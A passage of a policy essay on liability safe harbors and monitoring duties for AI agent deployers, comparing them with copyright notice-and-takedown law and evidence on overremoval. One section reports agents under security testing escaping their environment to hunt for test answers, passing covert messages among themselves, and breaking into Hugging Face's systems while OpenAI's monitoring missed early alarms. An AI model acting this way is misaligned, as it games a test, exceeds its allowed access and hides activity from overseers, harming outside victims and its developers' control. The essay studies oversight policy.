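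A deployer could evade such a rule by changing one line of the instructions and calling the result a new version with no complaints against it, much as Cox reset its subscribers' complaint counts. The count should continue until the deployer can show that the fault is gone, for example by running the new version many times against a dummy shop whose pages load slowly.

The rule also has to account for a deployer's size, because a deployer with a hundred times as many customers will receive more complaints even if its agent is safer. The Digital Services Act offers a useful model. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material. In deciding whether to suspend a user, the platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posts, how serious they are, and what the user intended.

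### Ten transactions a minute

Suppose an agent makes 10 wrongful transactions a minute. If the deployer stops it an hour after receiving a notice, the agent makes 600 more in that time. If the deployer takes the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows, the agent makes 28,800. If the deployer takes three and a half weeks, as Vimeo did, the agent makes 352,800.

Those figures leave out the time before the notice arrives. If r is the number of wrongful transactions a minute, a the minutes before the deployer receives a notice and b the minutes it then takes to respond, the total is

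r × (a + b)

If the fault begins at midnight and the first victim complains at six in the morning, the agent has already made 3,600 transactions. A one-hour deadline then limits the total to 4,200, compared with 32,400 under a 48-hour deadline, but no deadline can prevent the first 3,600. At the same rate, the thirty chair orders would take three minutes.

An automatic limit works better for fast errors. If the deployer's software pauses the agent after 50 unusual transactions and asks a person to review them, the loss is limited to those 50 transactions, whether the person responds in ten minutes or two days.

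Removing a video ends its display on the site, but stopping an agent doesn't undo a payment, deletion or leak that has already happened. A bank can often reverse a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. A company can restore deleted files if it has a backup. After a leak, it can change a stolen password, but it can't make a medical diagnosis private again. A response deadline for agents should therefore cover repair as well as stopping. The deployer should have to cancel pending orders, return any money it still can, and tell the people affected about anything it can't undo.

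A short deadline would be hard on small deployers, because a company of three people can't have someone awake at every hour to read complaints. It could let its software pause an agent automatically whenever a complaint arrives, but then anyone could stop a stranger's agent by complaining about it. A day may be reasonable for errors that are easy to reverse. An hour is already long for an agent that moves money or controls other people's computers, and a company that can't respond that quickly should probably set much lower automatic limits.

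### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a hard case for any rule based on notices. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and there was no outside user. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in a closed environment and without some of the safeguards in its commercial products. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for them.

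OpenAI had warnings well before this. On June 27, a security alarm led its staff to agents that were probing its internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted security tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new way to pass messages to one another and had reached the internet.

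Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, an average of 2.7 a minute, according to the company's summary in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator powers over several of its server clusters. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

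Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the agents, and its staff cut off their access on July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of Hugging Face's security systems had raised warnings earlier, but nobody had connected them in time. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

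Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI seems not to have known that its agents had hacked an outsider until Hugging Face went public. On July 17 OpenAI still had not made the connection, and it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that the attacker was its own agents. OpenAI announced this on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure,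 as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

A notice could have helped only if Hugging Face had known much earlier whom to send it to. Suppose it had sent OpenAI a perfect notice at 22:43 UTC on July 11, when, by noze's account, a stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters at once. With a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI could have responded more than eight hours after the agents' last recorded action and still been on time. With a one-hour deadline, it could have prevented the roughly 5,000 actions of July 12 and 13, but about 70% of the total had already happened.

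Other outsiders were in no better position. From July 9 the agents stored material in a customer's account at another online service, using a password that someone had exposed on the internet. The account's owner might have noticed a stranger using it, but would have had little reason to suspect OpenAI. Some commercial agents now attach a signature to their requests, but that would not have helped either, because these agents worked through other people's accounts and services. Hugging Face did find the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If it had sent that name to OpenAI on July 13, OpenAI could have started looking a week earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but in time to stop the agents from breaking further into OpenAI's own systems.

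OpenAI was the company best placed to stop the attack, and it had its first alarm 12 days before the attack began. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he didn't understand why leading AI companies don't analyze their agents' logs, which he considers basic monitoring. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

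Stopping the agents completely took OpenAI longer than any deadline in this section except Vimeo's. It halted the tests on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. Much of this was precaution, since the attack on Hugging Face had ended on July 13. Still, the company took nine days to find every running version of models that it had built and ran on computers it controlled. Shutting them down did not reverse the theft, because the agents had already copied five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face, and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

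Under a safe harbor that counted only outside notices, OpenAI would have been immune for the whole attack, because nobody told it that its agents were responsible until July 20. For agents, the time to respond should therefore also run from the deployer's own alarms. OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule for itself. Its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. An agent making 10 wrongful transactions a minute could still make 300 in that time, but the deployer would not have to wait for a victim to work out whom to blame. But if this rule became law, a company could escape the deadline by having no alarms.

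## Whether a protected provider must monitor

Lawmakers could close that loophole by requiring deployers to monitor their agents. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe decided against a general monitoring requirement for hosts, yet the largest hosts now scan almost everything their users upload.

### The rules against general monitoring

Under section 512(m) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, headed "Protection of privacy", a host's safe harbor does not depend on "monitoring its service" or looking for signs of infringement. The only exception is for standard technical measures. A tool qualifies as standard only if copyright owners and online services developed it together by broad consensus, anyone can use it on reasonable terms, and it does not impose substantial costs on services.

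Congress expected filters to emerge this way. None had in nearly 25 years, according to *A Roadmap to Reform Section 512 of the Copyright Act*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that wants hosts to do more against piracy. This is not very surprising, because a host that doesn't want to filter can withhold its agreement.

The European rule is stronger than Section 512(m), which only limits what a host must do to keep its safe harbor. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act stops governments from imposing any "general obligation to monitor" on hosts. Recital 30 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Recitals DSA 30*, also rules out indirect pressure to monitor, but it allows authorities to order monitoring "in a specific case".

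The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main reasons against a general duty to monitor in 2012, when it refused to make the social network Netlog filter everything its users posted. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians, wanted the filter to run indefinitely at Netlog's expense. The Court thought the filter would cost Netlog too much, would process personal information about every user, and might block lawful posts because it could not reliably distinguish them from unlawful ones.

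Keller (2019), in *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation*, shows that a filter with a small error rate can still make many mistakes. Facebook's users were posting more than half a million comments a minute, so a filter that was wrong 0.1% of the time would have made 720,000 mistakes a day. Better software can make filters cheaper and more accurate, but it doesn't make a filter that reads every private message any less intrusive.

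### How Content ID works

Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, and YouTube launched its own filter, Content ID, the same year. The courts later confirmed that YouTube had no duty to search its site, but by then it was searching anyway. YouTube's *How Content ID works* and its other help pages describe the process:

1. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or a film. Only owners with a large body of work that people often upload can use the system.
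2. YouTube's software turns the file into a digital fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or pictures. YouTube keeps adjusting the software to recognize copies that someone has mirrored, recolored or shifted in pitch.
3. When anyone uploads a video, the software compares it with the stored fingerprints.
4. If it finds a match, it applies a rule that the owner chose in advance. The owner can block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the revenue, or just track how many people watch. The rule can vary by country and by the length of the match, and the owner can send doubtful matches to its own staff.
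5. The uploader can dispute the claim, and the owner has 30 days to answer. If the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, which gives the owner seven days. An owner that still wants the video down must then send a formal removal request, which brings the case back to section 512.

YouTube's Content ID system made 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's latest transparency report. Only 4,454 copyright owners used the system that year, but they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. The 295,531 owners who sent requests through YouTube's ordinary web form, which is much closer to what Congress intended, accounted for a small part of the rest.

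Copyright owners chose to run advertisements on more than 90% of Content ID claims, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion. This helps explain why monitoring grew without a legal duty to monitor. An owner often earns more from a fan's upload than from removing it, and YouTube keeps the video. No one would make money this way from finding an agent's thirty phantom orders.

### Private deals and automated notices

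YouTube also lets copyright owners who use its web form request automatic blocking of later copies of removed material, which section 512 does not require. According to YouTube, this stopped more than 4 million uploads in the second half of 2023. Lawyers call a legal requirement to block such copies a stay-down duty. In practice, this duty requires filtering, because a host can recognize a returning video only by checking every new one.

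TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram avoid part of the problem by buying licences for some of the music and other material that their users add to posts. ICLE argues that the safe harbor gives services too little reason to buy licences, because they can earn money from pirated material until its owner complains. Yet these companies do buy them, which suggests that the safe harbor is not the only thing that matters to them.

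Copyright owners also use software to send notices. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than 5 billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 fifteen years earlier. Many of the requests concerned pages that had never been in Google's index. Requests arrived at a rate of more than 150 a second, so software must be writing nearly all of them and reading most of them. If victims could also use software to report agents, a deployer that did no monitoring might still receive more notices than its staff could read.

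### Europe's exceptions

In Europe, the law now requires some monitoring. A Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' refugee policy and added a comment calling Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. She wanted Facebook to remove it and to stop anyone from posting it again.

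Under EU law, a national court can order a host to remove any post identical to one that a court has found illegal, no matter who posted it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). The order can also cover equivalent posts, which convey essentially the same message in different words. But it must specify what the host should look for, and software must be able to find the posts without the host having to make an "independent assessment" of each one.

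Keller points out that Facebook would seemingly have to scan every post by every user to comply. In the eBay case, the Court had said that a host could not be required to actively monitor all its customers' data. After *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, monitoring appears to count as specific if a court has identified the content in advance, no matter how many people the host must monitor to find it.

Keller also thinks the ban on independent assessment could make filters worse, because a court can't order a host to have its staff check what the filter removes. A filter for the words "fascist party", another of the insults in the case, would catch news reports and jokes between friends. An Austrian court had suggested blocking the insults only when they appeared beside a picture of Glawischnig-Piesczek. That would reduce mistakes, but it would require Facebook to run facial recognition on other people's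 photographs.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive goes further, for services such as YouTube that make money by sharing large amounts of material from users. Such a service is directly liable for copyrighted works in its users' uploads, and cannot use the ordinary hosting exemption against those claims. If it has no licence, it can escape liability only by showing that it:

- made its best efforts to get one;
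- made its best efforts to keep out particular works, once their owners had supplied the information needed to recognize them;
- removed works promptly when it received a notice, and made its best efforts to keep them from returning.

New services with a small turnover have lighter duties.

Article 17 also creates no general monitoring obligation, by its own terms. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the duties requiring services to keep unlicensed works off their sites, arguing that services could not meet them without filters. In 2022 the Court agreed that the largest services would have to filter, but it upheld the article. A service need not block an upload if it would have to judge for itself whether the upload was illegal, and it may not use a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. European law therefore still forbids imposing a general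 duty to monitor, but a large video site can hardly comply with Article 17 without scanning every upload.

### Digital replicas

Congress is considering similar duties for digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance, usually made with AI. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on replicas in July 2024. Yuan (2024) reported in *Federal AI deepfake law should have safe harbor for online platforms* that the Office favored a notice-and-takedown system close to Section 512. The Office also wanted to exclude replicas from Section 230's protection so that hosts would have a reason to remove them.

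The NO FAKES Act would require more of hosts. Under an earlier version, a host that received a notice would have had to remove all instances of the replica, and EFF warned that every copy made, transmitted or displayed would be a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty. Even a host that could prove it had reasonably believed the material was lawful might have owed up to $1 million. EFF also argued that hosts would find these notices harder to check than copyright notices. A host can check a copyright notice by comparing the video with the original recording, but it can't tell from a video whether the singer agreed to be imitated.

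The 2026 version answers some of this criticism. Users could contest a removal through a counter-notice, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as the most significant change. According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, some services would have to find and remove other uploads matching the digital fingerprint of a replica they had already taken down. In *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, gives the maximum liability as $25,000 per work for a platform that meets all the safe harbor's conditions and $750,000 for one that doesn't.

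A fingerprint covers much less than "all instances" suggests. It finds copies of one fake song but won't match a new AI-generated song in the same singer's voice. The difference between $25,000 and $750,000 may still lead cautious hosts to search for more than the bill requires.

EFF still opposes the bill, which Trendacosta (2026) described in *Tell Congress* as another layer of internet censorship. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, although three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on June 24, and both chambers have yet to vote on it.

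The Deepfake Liability Act would change Section 230 instead. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Jake Auchincloss introduced it on December 1, 2025. According to Deseret News, a platform would keep its immunity only if it took basic steps to prevent cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, investigated credible complaints, and removed intimate images that victims reported. Auchincloss said the bill aimed to move platforms from a "reactive" approach to a proactive one. But "basic steps" could mean anything from a reporting button to a scan of every upload, and a platform that could lose its immunity would be inclined to scan. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

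### Monitoring an agent

A deployer can record each action as its agent takes it for little more than the cost of storage, whereas a host has to build a special system to learn what is in its users' videos.

Checking the records can also take little staff time. Consider the deployer described earlier, whose agent runs 40,000 errands a week and floods about four shops with repeat orders. Suppose a program scans the records and catches all four cases, but also wrongly flags one innocent errand in a thousand. It would produce about 44 alerts a week, which an employee spending 15 minutes on each could review in about 11 hours.

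Software can do some checks without an employee. It can apply a rule such as "refuse a second identical order within an hour unless the user approves it", but it can't reliably apply "do not inconvenience small shops". The Court drew a similar line in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. A stay-down duty written like the order-limit rule would also be easier for a deployer to meet than for a host, since one change to the ordering tool would cover every errand. But such a rule only stops a fault that someone has already identified, so it may miss an agent that does damage in an unfamiliar way.

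The privacy argument is much stronger for agents than for video sites. Most people who upload a video to YouTube want others to watch it. An agent that sorts a woman's mail and pays her bills leaves a record of her messages, bank balances and purchases. The record may also include letters from her doctor or her sister, who never agreed to let a company read them. Even the employee checking the chair orders might see the man's home address and who was coming to his party.

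Mistakes in a deployer's monitoring would usually harm lawful speech less than mistakes in a host's filtering do, because most false alarms would only delay a task. The exception is an agent that writes for its user. If the deployer's software blocks an angry but truthful letter to a newspaper, it suppresses lawful speech just as a bad upload filter does, and nobody else ever sees what it blocked.

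### The incentive not to look

According to ICLE, some copyright owners objected before Congress passed the DMCA that making liability depend on knowledge would encourage online services to be "willfully blind". A safe harbor for AI agents would raise the same problem.

Under a rule like section 512, a company that finds a fault risks liability if a court later decides it was too slow to fix it. Looking for faults therefore costs money and creates legal risk, and a company can avoid both by not looking.

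In the example, if each flooded shop loses $5,000, the agent costs shops $20,000 a week. If the employee earns $50 an hour, reviewing the alerts costs $550 a week, so the review would be worth paying for if it prevented one flood every nine weeks. But a deployer that is immune until someone complains saves $550 a week by skipping the review, while the shops bear the $20,000 in losses.

The willful-blindness rule from the YouTube case applies when a provider deliberately avoids confirming a specific suspicion. It would rarely apply to a deployer that never reads its records, because that deployer has no such suspicion.

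Deployers do have other reasons to monitor their agents. An agent that wastes its users' money will lose customers, so its deployer will want to find such faults. The incentive is weakest when the harm falls on strangers, because the agent's user may be perfectly satisfied.

European law removes a small part of the problem. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates its service voluntarily and in good faith, but whatever it discovers still counts as knowledge.

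### Three possible rules

A legislature designing a safe harbor for deployers could require no monitoring, require logs but no review of them, or require deployers to detect certain serious harms.

| Rule | Cost to the deployer | Who sees users' information | Incentive not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to monitor | None | Nobody, if the deployer keeps no records | Strong |
| Keep logs, open them after a complaint | Storage and security | Staff who handle complaints | Still strong before a complaint |
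| Detect listed serious harms | Software, and staff to check alerts | Software sees most of it, staff see alerts | Weak for listed harms |

Having no duty to monitor makes sense for a cloud service that runs other companies' agents, because it would have to search its customers' data to learn what the agents were doing, but much less sense for a deployer that built the agent. Without that duty, the deployer could truthfully answer the chair-rental shop's complaint by saying that it had no record of the errand and did not know what had gone wrong.

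A duty to keep logs would solve that problem. After the shop's complaint, the deployer could find the cause and look for other shops with the same pattern of orders. The EU's AI Act already sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A shopping agent would not normally fall into that class.

But keeping records can invade privacy even if nobody reads them. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies store details of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. It held that the storage itself interfered with people's privacy and that the law went further than necessary. Those records left out what people had said, which an agent's log would often include. A duty to keep logs should therefore have a short time limit, perhaps 90 days, with an extension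 for any errand someone has complained about.

Logs that nobody reads also don't help stop an attack before a complaint arrives. A rule that only required OpenAI to store its agents' logs would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face any sooner.

The law could require deployers to detect a list of specific harms, such as breaking into other people's computers, moving large sums of money without approval, and deleting data in bulk. Banks already have a comparable duty to watch for signs of money laundering. The list should be short and precise, because each addition gives the deployer another reason to search through users' mail. The law should also require reasonable efforts, as Article 17 does, rather than perfect results. If a deployer lost its immunity for missing one incident, it would set its software to flag almost anything.

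Requiring providers to monitor also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Federal law requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they know about, but it does not require them to search even for those. If the government forced them to search, a court might treat them as acting for the government, which generally needs a warrant to look through someone's private files. Making detection a condition of an optional safe harbor would reduce this risk because a deployer could decline the protection, but courts might not consider that choice voluntary.

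The best rule for deployers that run their own agents would probably require them to keep short-term logs and to detect a few serious harms. The thirty chair orders would not be among those harms, so the shop owner would still have to complain, but the deployer would have the records to act on her complaint. For the serious harms, the law should treat a deployer that fails to run the required checks as knowing whatever they would have found, so that a company could not protect itself by failing to monitor.

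## Evidence on removing too much and too little

A deployer with good logs still has to decide how to respond to each complaint. Hosts have faced the same decision for more than 25 years. Free-speech advocates say that hosts remove too much lawful material, while copyright owners say that they leave too much pirated material online. Both can be right, because a host's incentives change when it receives a notice.

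### When a host keeps an item

Let v be the value of an item to the host, p the chance that a notice about it is right, and L the liability the host would face for keeping the item if the notice is right. A host that considers only money will keep the item if

v > p × L

Suppose the holiday video in the earlier example would earn the site $5 in advertising, and L is $30,000, the top of the ordinary range of statutory damages for one work. The site will then remove the video whenever p is above about 0.017%, or one in 6,000. Removal would be cheaper even if 999 out of 1,000 such notices were wrong.

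In practice the expected liability is usually smaller, because many copyright owners never sue. If only one in a hundred sued, the expected liability would be $300, and the site would remove the video whenever p was above about 1.7%. Having an employee who earns $50 an hour spend 15 minutes checking whether the notice is right would cost $12.50, more than twice what the video is worth.

Before a notice arrives, a host in the safe harbor generally owes nothing for an infringing video that it doesn't know about. L is then zero, so the host will keep anything that earns it money, including pirated films. The inequality therefore predicts that hosts will remove too little before a notice and too much after one.

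### False complaints about Mill and Multatuli

Researchers can test for overremoval by complaining about material they know is lawful. In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung put a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on one website in Britain and another in the United States. They complained to both hosts in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British host took the page down almost immediately, while the American host replied with detailed questions, as Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*.

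The American host asked the complainant to declare good faith, and the researchers stopped there. Nas (2004) reports in *The Multatuli Project* that they thought this host might also have removed the chapter if they had made the false declaration, since nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. With only two hosts, the test can't show that American law made the difference.

Nas repeated the experiment with ten Dutch providers for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The text was an 1871 work by the famous Dutch author Multatuli, and the page stated that it was in the public domain. An invented legal adviser with a Hotmail address claimed the copyright for an invented society. Seven providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Two of the seven first sent the adviser a questionnaire but accepted answers that contained no evidence. Another gave him its customer's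 address, telephone number and year of birth, which he had not asked for.

Only one provider, XS4ALL, showed that it had read the page and knew the copyright had expired. UPC left the text up because it doubted the sender's identity, and Freeler never dealt with the complaint. A host may therefore leave lawful material online only because it is slow to handle complaints.

The main strength of this method is that we can be certain all seven removals were wrong. But Nas arranged for the customer never to reply when a provider asked for his side, and expects most real customers would have replied or removed the text themselves. The test also can't measure how many real complaints are false. It covered only ten Dutch providers in 2004, when EU law did not say what a notice must contain, so it is a weak guide to large platforms today.

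### What hosts say they do

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices about how they worked. Four services said they removed everything they received a notice about. Another, which has a board to review borderline cases, described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Wrongly keeping an item could cost a service up to $150,000 per work, while wrongly removing one carried almost no legal risk.

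Services with loyal users and a manageable number of notices were more willing to reject a notice or ask the sender to withdraw it. One service noticed that a contractor was targeting fans' work too aggressively and told the copyright owner's head office, which approved the work and withdrew the notice. For such services, v includes the goodwill of users who might leave, so it can be far more than the advertising revenue from one item.

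In the interviews, hosts explain why they remove doubtful material, but their answers can't show how often they make mistakes. Outsiders can't check confidential answers, and services that agree to an interview may be more careful than those that refuse.

### Flawed notices and wrongful removals

Urban and colleagues also studied notices in Lumen, a public archive. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million sent between May and October 2013, and a team that included law students compared each claimed work with the material the sender wanted removed. The two clearly did not match in 4.2% of requests. For example, one notice in the archive asked for the removal of a song by the singer Usher but pointed to a film called *House of Usher*. If the same rate held for all the requests, about 4.5 million would be mismatched, though the margin of error puts the number between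 2 million and 7 million.

A larger share of requests, 28.4%, raised questions about validity. The most common problem was that a request did not properly identify the work or the material (15.4%), followed by possible fair use (7.3%). An earlier study of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005 found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31%, so the problem is older than mass automation.

Some news reports said that almost 30% of all piracy notices were problematic. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the research covered only notices in Lumen, most of which had gone to Google. Urban and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also disclose that Google helped fund the work, but say it did not direct the research or see the results before publication. The narrow sample matters more than the funding because Google's web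 search received 99.8% of the requests, and a search engine removes a link while the page itself stays online.

A flawed notice doesn't necessarily cause a wrongful removal. One enforcement company sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012, and those requests can't have taken anything away from anyone. A notice that looks valid can still lead to the removal of lawful material if the sender is lying. The coders may also have missed some flawed notices, because in 26% of cases they could not examine the material and gave the sender the benefit of the doubt.

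Requests to Google's image search raised questions about validity more often, at 70.2% of a separate sample of 1,732. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and without that person the figure falls to 36.8%. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) reports that Google removed 58.8% of the links. If both figures describe the same requests, at least 29% of the requests were questionable and still succeeded, though some of those may have been valid.

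Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren came closer to measuring wrongful removal, using 9,890 requests to Google Search about Israeli websites from the same six months. Of these requests, 66% had nothing to do with copyright, according to *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, a summary on the Copyright Evidence wiki. Many senders wanted to hide pages they considered inaccurate or defamatory. But only about 10% of the removals were questionable, and about 5% of the sample was probably lawful material that Google had removed. Google may have rejected most of the misdirected requests, so the share of bad notices may be a poor guide to the share of bad removals. Misdirected requests may also be unusually common in Israel, because people there could not use Google's privacy request form for Europeans and may have used the copyright form instead.

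The EU now collects far more data than any of these researchers had. Under the Digital Services Act, all but small platforms must send the European Commission their reasons for each removal or restriction, and the Commission publishes them in a database that holds billions of records. The records show how often platforms rely on automation, and that they cite their own terms of service much more often than the law. But the records don't include the posts, so researchers can't tell from them alone whether a removal was right. They also leave out complaints that platforms rejected, which researchers would need to judge whether platforms remove too little. To measure both errors, independent reviewers would need a random sample of complaints and the posts they refer to.

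### Learning to remove

Fiala and Husovec tested in a laboratory whether incentives alone can produce overremoval. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University and had one student in each pair play the host and the other the uploader, without telling them what the game represented. The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, which stood for deciding whether an item was illegal. Each illegal item the host kept added ten percentage points to its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds. Removing a lawful item cost the host little or nothing.

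In the first 15 rounds, 28% of the hosts' decisions were wrong. In the last 15 rounds, 42% were wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were removals of lawful items. By then the hosts had learned that removal was safer, and they were removing more than half of all lawful items and leaving up about a quarter of the illegal ones.

Other pairs played the later rounds with an outside body that could overrule the host, and the host had to pay if it lost. With the outside body, 75% of cases ended correctly, compared with 58% without it. The hosts' first decisions did not become significantly more accurate overall, so most of the gain came from uploaders who complained and won. The researchers programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. The Digital Services Act's dispute bodies can make mistakes and can't force a platform to follow their decisions, so they will probably help less.

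The experiment shows that people with no interest in copyright will learn to remove too much when only one kind of mistake is heavily penalized. It can't show how much lawful material YouTube removes, because the researchers chose the penalties and the students were judging mazes. Fiala and Husovec also warn that a host facing a heavy penalty for wrongful removal might start keeping illegal material.

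### Why copyright owners say the balance has tilted

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2020 report, the product of a study lasting several years, considered the problem of removing too little. It concluded that Congress's original balance had been "tilted askew" (quoted in Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders*, 2020). Online services told the Office that section 512 was a success. Copyright owners complained that individual creators could not use it effectively, and described a "whack-a-mole" problem in which files reappeared after hosts removed them.

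The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* page lists the areas where practice has departed from what Congress intended, including who qualifies for protection, how hosts treat repeat infringers, and how specific a notice must be. The Office recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change. In a later letter to senators, it said its recommendations covered twelve areas, the first of which was clarifying the difference between actual and red-flag knowledge.

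Techdirt objects that the Office weighed the interests of copyright owners against those of online services and left out the public's interests. The Office's conclusion is also mainly a judgment about what Congress intended. It is based largely on testimony and does not measure how much pirated material remains online.

The testimony is plausible, though. Suppose a film company needs three days to find a pirated copy and have it removed, and someone uploads another copy a day after each removal. The film is online three days out of every four, even if the host obeys every notice immediately. A host could remove everything it receives a notice about, as four of the services in the interviews did, and still give the company very little protection.

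There are few reliable figures on how often removed files return. YouTube automatically blocked more than 4 million repeat uploads in half a year, which suggests that the number is large, but we can't calculate from that figure what share of removed files come back. In the Israeli study, the infringing material was still on the original page in 85% of the cases in which Google had removed the link. This is a different problem from files returning, because nobody had removed the material. Copyright owners also told Urban and colleagues about foreign sites that ignore notices and are beyond the reach of American courts. Changing the safe harbor would do little about those sites.

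ICLE argues that section 512 requires hosts to do little more than react after the damage is done. It accepts that any rule requiring more moderation will lead to the removal of some harmless material, and says the question is whether preventing more illegal activity is worth that loss. But the law professor Matthew Sag writes in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that there is no easy way to compare the lawful expression that safe harbors make possible with the expression that false claims suppress, or to weigh either against the harm to copyright owners.

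There is good evidence that many hosts remove material after a notice without checking it carefully. The evidence is much weaker on how much lawful material is removed in total and how much pirated material remains. Proof of many wrongful removals would not refute the Copyright Office, since the same host could remove lawful videos that someone has complained about and keep pirated ones that nobody has reported.

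### The same choice for agents

Little public data exists on how companies respond to complaints about agents, so the predictions below are inferences from the inequality. The table applies the inequality to five decisions, using made-up but realistic figures. For the shop, p is the chance that an agent's visit goes wrong, and the amount at stake is the shop's own loss.

| Decision | Value given up | Expected cost if the complaint or fear is right | Company acts if p is above |
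|---|---|---|---|
| Host removes a video | $5 | $30,000 | 0.017% |
| Cloud service suspends a small customer's agent | $5 | $30,000 | 0.017% |
| Deployer pauses one errand | $1 | $300 | 0.33% |
| Shop turns away an agent | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| Deployer withdraws its agent for a week | $40,000 | $600 | Never |

The deployer in the table is the one from earlier sections, whose agent runs 40,000 errands a week and floods about four shops with repeat orders. Assume it earns $1 an errand. If a shop owner complains while the orders are still arriving, the deployer can pause that errand and lose only $1. She could lose $5,000, and she already knows which company to blame. If, as before, there is a 20% chance that she sues and a 30% chance that she wins if she does, the deployer's expected liability is $300, so it will pause the errand on almost any complaint, including some false ones.

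Withdrawing the agent from every customer would cost the deployer $40,000 a week. If the agent keeps running, four more shops will lose $20,000 between them, but the deployer has only a 3% chance of paying for each loss because the owners still have to find out which company ran the agent. The deployer therefore expects to pay $600, so it will keep the agent running even if it is certain that the complaint is right. Liability alone would make withdrawal worthwhile only if strangers were losing more than $1.3 million a week.

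Repairing an agent would usually be better for everyone than withdrawing it. Suppose a limit on repeat orders costs $3,000 to build and test. It would save the shops $20,000 in the first week, but the deployer would need five weeks to recover the cost at $600 a week. A deployer that plans to keep the agent for a year would make the repair at once, but one that expects to replace the model next month might not.

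Deployers will therefore tend to respond quickly to a problem with a single errand and too slowly to a fault that affects all their customers. They will probably act faster when the agent could injure someone or discriminate against job applicants, since L is much larger in those cases, or when the press might report the problem.

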